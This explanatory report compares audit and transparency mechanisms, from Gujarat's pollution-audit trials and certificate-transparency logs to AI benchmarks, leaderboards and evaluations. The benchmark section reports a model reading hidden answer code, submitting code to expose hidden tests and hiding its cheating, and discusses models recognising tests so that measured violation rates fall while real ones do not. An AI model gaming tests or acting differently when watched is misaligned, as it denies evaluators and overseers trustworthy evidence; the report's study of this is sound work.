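The trial convinced the regulator to act. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes guidelines from 2015 that require random assignment of auditors. J-PAL is a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Duflo, then its director, said in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that "key components" of the tested system were going into use across the state, which may mean less than the full system. 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, attributes the reform partly to local conditions. Gujarat's courts had long monitored pollution regulation, citizens had campaigned on it, and even the industry and the auditors agreed that the old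 system did not work. Regulators elsewhere may have less agreement to build on.

### More inspections, but little less pollution

In the second trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, sending more of the regulator's own inspectors (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Their sample of 960 plants included the 473 from the audit trial. They doubled the rate of inspection at half of the 960 and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The officials who decided on penalties did not know whether a report came from a plant in the treatment group.

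The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. A comparison of average pollution in the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) shows a difference of 0.016 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A letter reminding plants of their legal obligations had no clear effect either.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did so little because they were assigned at random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the regulator punished.

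One plant's file shows what the regulator could achieve by following up persistently. Inspectors visited in September 2008, and the regulator ordered the plant to close the following January. The plant installed pollution-control equipment about two weeks later. Inspectors returned twice within a week and apparently found the equipment inadequate, because in May the regulator ordered the plant to close again. The plant then changed its production process, and in June the regulator let it reopen.

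To estimate the value of this discretion, the researchers built a model in which the regulator receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. In simulations with parameters set from the trial, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The trial itself compared only extra random inspections with no extra inspections, so the threefold figure rests on the model. The result is still good evidence for a central regulator that knows the industry and can choose where to look.

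The same study found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information, so the two trials support each other. They also suggest that random re-checks work well against dishonest auditors, because each auditor files many readings and cannot tell which ones will be checked, but that random inspection is a poor way to find the few worst polluters among hundreds of plants.

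### What AI auditing could copy

An AI regulator could copy random assignment and pooled payment without first agreeing on how to measure safety, because both address the auditor's incentives, whatever the auditor examines. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems in several industries, argues that an external audit may be no different from an internal one if the company picks the auditor, pays for the work, sets its scope and faces few consequences afterwards. Certification does not solve this problem, since all the auditors who filed false readings under Gujarat's old system were certified.

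Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Disclosure alone would probably do little, because everyone in Gujarat already knew who paid the auditors. Standard terms would be closer to what worked there, especially if they also guaranteed enough time and money for the tests. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra model, and low fees similarly limited the audits in Gujarat.

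Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and all of them could take the same standard measurements. In AI, a group that specialises in biological risks cannot simply replace one that studies deception. An evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of time, as in financial auditing. An AI regulator could assign an auditor for several years and still prevent the company from dismissing the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

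Re-checking audits and paying auditors for accuracy both require a measurement that a second team can repeat. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar results if the plant is running the same way. The nearest equivalent in AI is a fixed set of test questions put to a fixed version of a model. Answers vary between runs, but a second team can repeat the test many times and see whether the reported score is plausible. The company would have to preserve the exact version the first team tested, including its safeguards. If the model can recognise the test, both teams may get the same misleading result.

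A judgement that safeguards are adequate is much harder to re-check. When an evaluator finds a jailbreak, as the UK's AISI did with GPT-5.5, another team can try the same method. When an evaluator finds none, a second team that succeeds may have been luckier or more skilled, and a second team that also fails proves little. Paying evaluators for agreement with a re-check would then be risky, because they could earn more by guessing the second team's likely answer. An AI regulator should therefore pay for accuracy only on repeatable tests, and ask evaluators to record their methods so that others can examine their other judgements.

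Accurate audits may also have less effect on AI companies than they had on Gujarat's factories. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the study. Even so, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, possibly including the dirtiest. An AI company that can decline an audit, or ignore one without penalty, has less reason to change its behaviour. A regulator could inspect every frontier developer because there are so few, but it would still have to choose which models, safeguards and incidents to examine closely. The second Gujarat trial is a reason to leave that choice to officials who know the companies well, and to give them the auditors' findings directly.

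## Public logs of web certificates: verification by many parties

Anyone can search a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, whereas the re-checks in Gujarat happened only because a team of researchers arranged and paid for them. Engineers at Google designed the certificate system after an attack in 2011, and people outside the certificate industry have since used it to catch serious failures.

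### How one bad authority endangers every website

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a file that links its web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of approved authorities and accept a certificate from any of them.

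Almost any authority on the list can vouch for any address. A Dutch authority, for example, can sign a certificate for google.com without asking Google. Someone who obtains such a certificate and can intercept a user's connection can pose as the real site, and the browser will show no warning.

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) found in *Black Tulip* that an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that sign certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one that covered Google's addresses. For weeks someone used that certificate to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

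DigiNotar kept the breach secret. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the company admitted it only after a person in Iran got a warning while trying to log in to Gmail and described it on a forum. DigiNotar soon went bankrupt.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more. DigiNotar had stored its activity logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs. Suspicious entries were therefore weak evidence of unauthorised actions, and the investigators could not rule out such actions where they found no suspicious entries.

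### How the logs work

The remedy is to record certificates where neither an authority nor an intruder can secretly edit them. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a design in which several organisations run public logs. The logs are append-only, meaning operators can add certificates but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Anyone can check the logs mathematically, so users do not have to trust the operators.

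The checks use a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. The logs use SHA-256, whose hashes are always 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A log combines its hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose the log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator first hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one is left:

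*a = H(0, A), b = H(0, B), c = H(0, C), d = H(0, D)*

*g = H(1, a, b), h = H(1, c, d)*

*k = H(1, g, h)*

Here *H* is the hash function, and the 0 or 1 at the start prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate. The last hash, *k*, is the root of the tree and depends on every certificate in the log. The operator regularly signs and publishes the current root.

To show that C is in the log, the operator supplies an **inclusion proof**, here *d* and *g*. The person checking already has C, so they can compute *c*, combine it with *d* to get *h*, and combine *g* with *h* to get the root. If the result matches the root the operator signed, C is in the log.

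The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. A log with 2³⁰ entries (about a billion) has 30 levels, so a proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Sending the hash of every entry would take about 34 gigabytes. Doubling the size of the log would add only 32 bytes to the proof.

A **consistency proof** shows that the operator has not changed the log's earlier entries. If a log grows from four certificates to eight, the old root *k* becomes the left half of the new tree, so the operator need only supply *l*, the hash of the right half. Anyone who saved *k* can compute *H(1, k, l)* and compare it with the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted one of the first four certificates, the two would not match. Other log sizes can need a longer proof, but for a log of 2³⁰ entries it never exceeds 31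 hashes, or 992 bytes.

Websites cannot wait for a log operator to rebuild its tree each time they need a certificate, so the operator immediately returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. An authority can send the log a draft, called a precertificate, and put the timestamp in the final version. The precertificate does not work in a browser, but Laurie and colleagues treat signing a false precertificate as equal to signing a false certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without valid timestamps. Many of these browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

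Verifiers called monitors download each new entry, recompute the root to confirm that the operator has shown them everything, and search for the addresses they are set up to watch. A bank can run its own monitor or pay for one, and a researcher with no connection to the bank can search the same log.

### What the logs revealed about Symantec

In September 2015 the logs exposed a failure at Symantec, a large American security company that owned several certificate authorities. During an internal test, one of them had signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was valid for one day. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google found it in the logs. Chrome had required logging for one premium type of certificate since January.

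Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the address owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using the logs and "a few minutes of work". After another internal audit, Symantec reported 164 more, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google shared what it found with other companies that maintain lists of trusted authorities so that they could check the findings independently. It also required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016.

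This requirement probably helped with the next discovery, because many of the certificates involved dated from later in 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported about 270 suspicious certificates he had found in the logs. Wilson, in *Symantec*, copied Ayer's message into Mozilla's public bug tracker. The message linked to the log entries so that readers could see the certificates themselves. Some were for example.com, whose owner confirmed to Ayer that it had not authorised them. Others listed an organisation named "test" in a Korean city also named "test".

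Symantec's *Issue T* traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a Korean partner that it allowed to approve applications. Symantec's software had flagged them, but CrossCert's managers had overridden the warnings. The Korean branch of Ernst & Young had given CrossCert a clean audit for the year to June 2016. Symantec pointed out that all 127 certificates fell outside that period, so the auditors could not have found them. However, it also learned that the audit had left out parts of CrossCert's operation to save money, and that the auditors had not mentioned the gap in their report. In Gujarat, too, saving money had made audits less thorough than they appeared.

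Other warnings were already public in Symantec's 2015 audit reports, which recorded that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that staff had failed to review system logs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, acknowledged in *CA/Symantec Issues* that it had not objected when it received those reports.

Google kept questioning Symantec, and by March 2017 the count had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, issued over several years, according to a Google statement quoted in ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Redmond Magazine (2017) reported that Symantec disputed the charge of improper validation. The larger count covers certificates that fell short of Chrome's rules, and most may have gone to legitimate owners. It also came largely from Symantec's answers to Google, so the logs prompted the investigation but did not reveal the full extent of the problem.

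### Many can detect, but few can punish

Ayer could search the logs without permission, but only the companies that maintain the lists of trusted authorities could stop browsers from accepting Symantec's certificates. After months of debate on public mailing lists, the main browser makers agreed to withdraw trust in stages. Under Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), in April 2018 Chrome would start rejecting certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would start rejecting nearly all the rest. Firefox adopted a similar timetable. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

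The penalty was severe, but it did not take full effect until 21 months after Ayer's report. Google had first proposed August 2017 for the first stage, and Mozilla late 2017. Websites needed time to replace the affected certificates, and a sudden ban would have hurt site owners who had done nothing wrong. An AI regulator might face the same difficulty if it wanted to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depended on.

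Google owned one of the addresses in the false certificates, ran some of the logs and made Chrome. A company in that position could treat a certificate authority unfairly, and Symantec could do little about it. The public evidence limited this risk because Mozilla and others could examine the same certificates and reach their own conclusions.

Control of the system has remained concentrated. Firefox did not require logged certificates until version 135, in February 2025, and it takes its list of trusted logs from Google's, according to Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). In August 2025 Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company. The logs have not replaced audits, because a record of certificates shows little about how a certificate authority is run. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance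 in the Web PKI* (2026) introduced new rules in July 2026 to make authorities' operations easier for auditors and the wider community to understand.

### When nobody is watching

A public log helps catch false certificates only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Millions of devices use the service at this numerical address, run by the internet company Cloudflare, to look up websites. Cloudflare operates a public log and sells customers alerts about false certificates, yet it did not notice for over 18 months. Its alert system did not cover numerical addresses, and it produced so many alerts that Cloudflare had not turned it on for all its own addresses.

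Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and a post about them appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff then mishandled two private reports before acting on a message to a public mailing list. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, which Fina described as internal tests. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most software that connects to this kind of service does not check for log timestamps, so the certificates could have worked with that software without appearing in any log.

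An operator can also show different people different versions of a log. It could show the victim a tree containing a false certificate and show everyone else a tree without it. Each tree would pass its own inclusion and consistency proofs. The victim and a monitor would discover this if they compared the roots they had received, and two conflicting roots signed by the operator would prove misconduct. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who uses the logs to exchange roots, but left the method to a later document.

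A correctly run log can still contain false information. The logs accurately recorded Fina's certificates, which named a fictional company, TEST D.D. A timestamp shows that an authority signed a certificate and that the owner of the web address has had a chance to see it. But the owner may not have looked, or the authority may have refused to cancel the certificate.

### From certificates to AI models

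Engineers already use similar logs for software and for the encryption keys in messaging apps. Blauzvern's *The Architecture of Accountability* lists Google's Pixel phones, WhatsApp and Signal among the users, and names AI models as a future use. An AI developer could publish the hash of a model without revealing the model, and anyone who later received the file could check that it matched the hash.

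Developers can already sign models that people download. Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer helped create a tool, released in 2025, that hashes every file in a model and signs the resulting list. If someone replaces a file on a download site, its hash will no longer match the signed list. The signature identifies who released the model, but it does not show that the developer tested it or trained it responsibly.

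Most people use frontier models over the internet and never receive the files. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) explains why this makes checking difficult. Its authors, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), describe four problems:

- **The copy problem:** whoever receives information can pass it on or misuse it. A developer that gives an evaluator its model's weights can no longer control where they go.
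- **The bundling problem:** people often have to reveal more than the fact in question. A driving licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the holder's name and address.
- **The edit problem:** the holder of information can change it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell. A developer could have one version of a model audited and sell another.
- **The recursive oversight problem:** a trusted third party can solve the first three, but it then holds the secrets and could misuse them, so someone has to check the checker.

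Certificate logs largely avoid the last problem because certificates are public, so anyone can inspect the log operators and nobody has to trust an inspector with secret information. But a developer's model weights and an evaluator's private test questions are secret, so AI oversight needs a way to check them without disclosing them.

One approach uses secure hardware, which keeps data encrypted while processing it and hides it even from the machine's owner. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere confirm which software is running.

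Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It records each release of the server software in a public append-only log and publishes the releases for researchers to examine. A user's device sends a request only to a server that attests to running a logged release, much as a browser accepts only logged certificates. If Apple installed software that stored people's requests, it would have to log that software, or users' devices would not send requests to the servers running it.

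An attested audit would apply the method to safety tests. The developer would load its model into secure hardware, and the evaluator would load its test questions. The chip would run the test and sign the score together with the hashes of the model and the test. Neither side would see what the other had loaded. A server could later attest to customers that it was running a model with the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta that anyone can download. Frontier models are much larger, so the prototype does not show that the method would be practical for them.

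Bluemke and colleagues proposed a public registry of models, audits and findings to accompany such tests. They warned in 2023 that general-purpose software for privacy-preserving computation was not ready for wide use. Secure hardware also shifts some of the recursive oversight problem to the chip maker, because others could forge attestations if the manufacturer leaked its keys. Researchers have broken several such systems, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself, and an AI developer or its cloud provider has that physical access. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the log for its service, so its users still depend heavily on one company.

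### Claims about AI that a log can support

Blauzvern divides a transparency system into four roles. A claimant makes a claim, a believer relies on it, a verifier checks it, and an arbiter acts if the claim is false. The claim must be falsifiable. "This model is safe" is falsifiable only if someone defines what would count as unsafe.

| Claim | What a log or attestation can establish |
|---|---|
| "We have not changed our safety policy since March." | Whether the current text matches the one the company logged in March |
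| "This is the model that the evaluator tested." | Whether the hashes match, if the server runs on attested hardware |
| "Our model refuses 99% of the requests in this test set." | Whether the test produced that score, but not whether the requests were realistic |
| "This model is safe." | Nothing beyond the results of particular tests |

Even the second claim needs care, because a hash of the weights does not cover everything that affects a model's behaviour. Developers add instructions, filters and monitoring around a model, and they can weaken these without changing the weights. A useful record would also include hashes of those parts. Developers update them often, so evaluators would have to decide which changes require a new test.

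A public registry that proved a model's identity could have shown customers that AISI had tested an earlier version of GPT-5.5, but it would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's fix for the jailbreak. Only another test could have shown whether the fix worked. Evaluation awareness could also distort an attested test as much as any other. Logging a redacted report, such as METR's assessment of AI research speed at Anthropic, would let outsiders confirm that nobody had later altered the text, but not check the evidence behind it.

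Logs could be more useful for investigating incidents. A developer could hash its internal records every hour and publish the root hash. This would reveal nothing about the records' contents, but an investigator with access to them could later detect whether a person or an AI agent had altered them since. DigiNotar's investigators had no such safeguard. The method would not help if someone falsified a record before the developer hashed it, or prevented the system from recording an action.

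An AI registry would also need people with a reason to watch it. Google has an interest in finding false certificates for google.com, but no single outsider is harmed as directly when a developer changes a model after an audit. Evaluators are the most likely to watch, because their reputations are at risk if a company attaches their results to a different model. They would still need someone who can refuse a product, as browser makers can, such as a regulator or a cloud company that declines to run models without a matching record.

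## Benchmarks, leaderboards and transparency scores

A public log can show that nobody has altered a test score since its publication, but even an accurately reported score can give a false picture of a model. When AI developers launch a model, they usually quote its results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. Leaderboards rank models by such results. Most buyers, journalists and officials cannot test a model themselves, so they rely on these numbers.

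### Publishing the best of many tries

On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method common in sports rankings. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

*probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))*

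A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. Not every pair of models has to meet, because the method accounts for each opponent's strength. But it assumes that each score comes from an unbiased sample of the model's contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

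Luck alone makes the highest of many scores too high. Suppose 27 versions are equally good. Each score will miss the true level by a random amount, because it depends on who happens to vote and what they ask. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that any one error is below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*), the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The chance that all 27 are below *x* is Φ(*x*)²⁷, which equals one half when *x* is about 1.95. The top-scoring version therefore has an even chance of scoring at least about 1.95 standard deviations above its true level.

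| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering one model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% ranges, the standard deviation is about 11, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average.

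LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two Aya scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score is taking advantage of exactly this kind of error. LMArena's better argument is that new votes dilute the luck. If a developer picks a version based on 1,000 votes and the public then casts 2,000 more, only about a third of the original luck remains in the score. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Luck therefore seems to distort the ranking modestly and temporarily, but the distortion is present at launch, when a high rank attracts the most attention.

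The larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less reliable. The paper reports in one passage that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. By the arithmetic above, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The simulation shows that selection raises scores but doesn't establish the size of the increase.

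Real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair if voters want what customers want and every developer gets the same number of tries. If some get more tries, a developer with weaker models can outrank a rival that entered only one. LMArena says that a policy it published in March 2024 let any developer submit as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

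Private testing also lets developers collect users' requests and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In their experiment, increasing Arena data from none to 70% of a model's training data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to the Arena's. LMArena replied that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so human voters might not have seen the same improvement.

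### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A model can also score well because its training data contained the answers, a problem known as contamination. This affected SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard test of programming skill for about 18 months. It contains real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping the 500 that passed.

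The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description. One passed only solutions containing a function called *get_annotation*, although a programmer could fix the problem without it. Other tests checked for fixes to additional issues that the description left out.

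The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and the rate among the rest is probably lower. But it still amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If passing those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's reference number. OpenAI also found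 evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training, but the examples do not show how many points each model gained as a result.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate team of software engineers judged 249 to be.

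The engineers counted 482 sound tasks. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587, so it must have passed at least 105 that the engineers called broken. Some of those probably had tests too lax to catch an incomplete repair, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Lax tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so nobody can correct a published score simply by subtracting the broken tasks.

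### One model, several scores

Even with sound questions, the score depends on how the tester sets up and marks the test. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day or more, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

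When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code describing the expected answer. In others it submitted work in progress containing code to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also published results that treated them differently.

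| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting these runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed the task without the shortcut, while counting them as successes gives it credit for finding a leaked answer. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate places the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and that the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

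METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The outside evaluation therefore depended partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

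A similar choice affected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A program called a harness shows the game to the model, passes back its moves, and controls what the model can remember. The benchmark's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, and drops the oldest part of the record when the record gets too long.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this handicapped its models, which normally keep their private reasoning and summarise a long record instead of cutting it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that allowing both raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that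 the model's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's memory features. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning set to "none".

OpenAI announced at launch that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with a score of 99.9%. Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness and Astra had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement, but about eightfold rather than the thirteenfold implied by the reports.

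Both harnesses are reasonable, since the standard one compares models under the same conditions and the other shows what a customer might get from OpenAI's full product. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels. The choice of method is riskier when a safety rule depends on the result. If a developer promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on how METR counted the broken rules. A policy like that needs to specify the harness and the marking rules before anyone sees the score.

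### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort a score even when the questions, harness and marking are all sound. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment to a substantial degree. In a smaller example from the contaminated SWE-bench run, GPT-5.2 wrote while working on its answer that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The remark shows that the model took tests into account, as a human programmer might, but not that it would have acted differently without them.

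Researchers can measure evaluation awareness in several ways. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or show it records of both tests and real use and ask which are which. They can also make a test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and a model that can tell tests from real use when asked may not do so when it isn't asked.

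A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly distort its safety score. For example, if a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of violations will be 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, a fourfold improvement, even though the model still breaks the rule in 10% of real tasks.

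METR therefore found some reassurance in the misconduct it saw from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating and its attempts to hide it were fairly overt, and OpenAI's internal monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably have caught more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who tests a model only before release cannot distinguish better evasion from a real improvement. METR thinks that distinguishing them requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

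### Who keeps the questions

When test questions are public, anyone can check them for faults, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench. But developers can also train on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. That trust can fail, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI.

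In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to almost all the solutions. Epoch could not publicly disclose OpenAI's role without permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but admitted that it had not done so consistently.

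These accounts don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not do so. A developer with the answers can still gain an advantage without training on them. It can run several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best result, as developers did on Chatbot Arena.

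Epoch responded by holding back the solutions to 50 problems so that it could test models itself. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that he believed OpenAI's result but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run that test.

A reserve of 50 problems can reveal only a large distortion. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, chance alone will usually put its score on 50 of them roughly between 13% and 37%. Its score on the other 250 would have to be about 13 points higher than its score on the reserve before luck became an unlikely explanation. A larger reserve would detect smaller distortions, but expert mathematicians need time to write each problem at this level of difficulty.

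Keeping questions secret is also hard once testing starts. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, testers have to send the questions there. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping them, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that it complied. OpenAI received the problems in the reserve, though not the solutions.

A keeper can reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of each question before a test and the question itself after retiring it. Anyone could then check that the questions had not changed and look for faults, though too late to correct decisions already based on the scores. The keeper would need a steady supply of new questions and someone to pay for them. FrontierMath shows that the first announcement should name the funder and state what the funder can see.

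### Scoring companies on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about its main model, such as the sources of its training data, the results of its risk tests and the number of people using it. They published the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), to show whether developers were becoming more open and to encourage them to publish more.

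In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently decided whether each company earned each point. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and discussed the rest. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
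|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers collected | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies, which could include newly released facts | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, and public documents for the other six | 41 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the change as a decline in transparency after a year of improvement. Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

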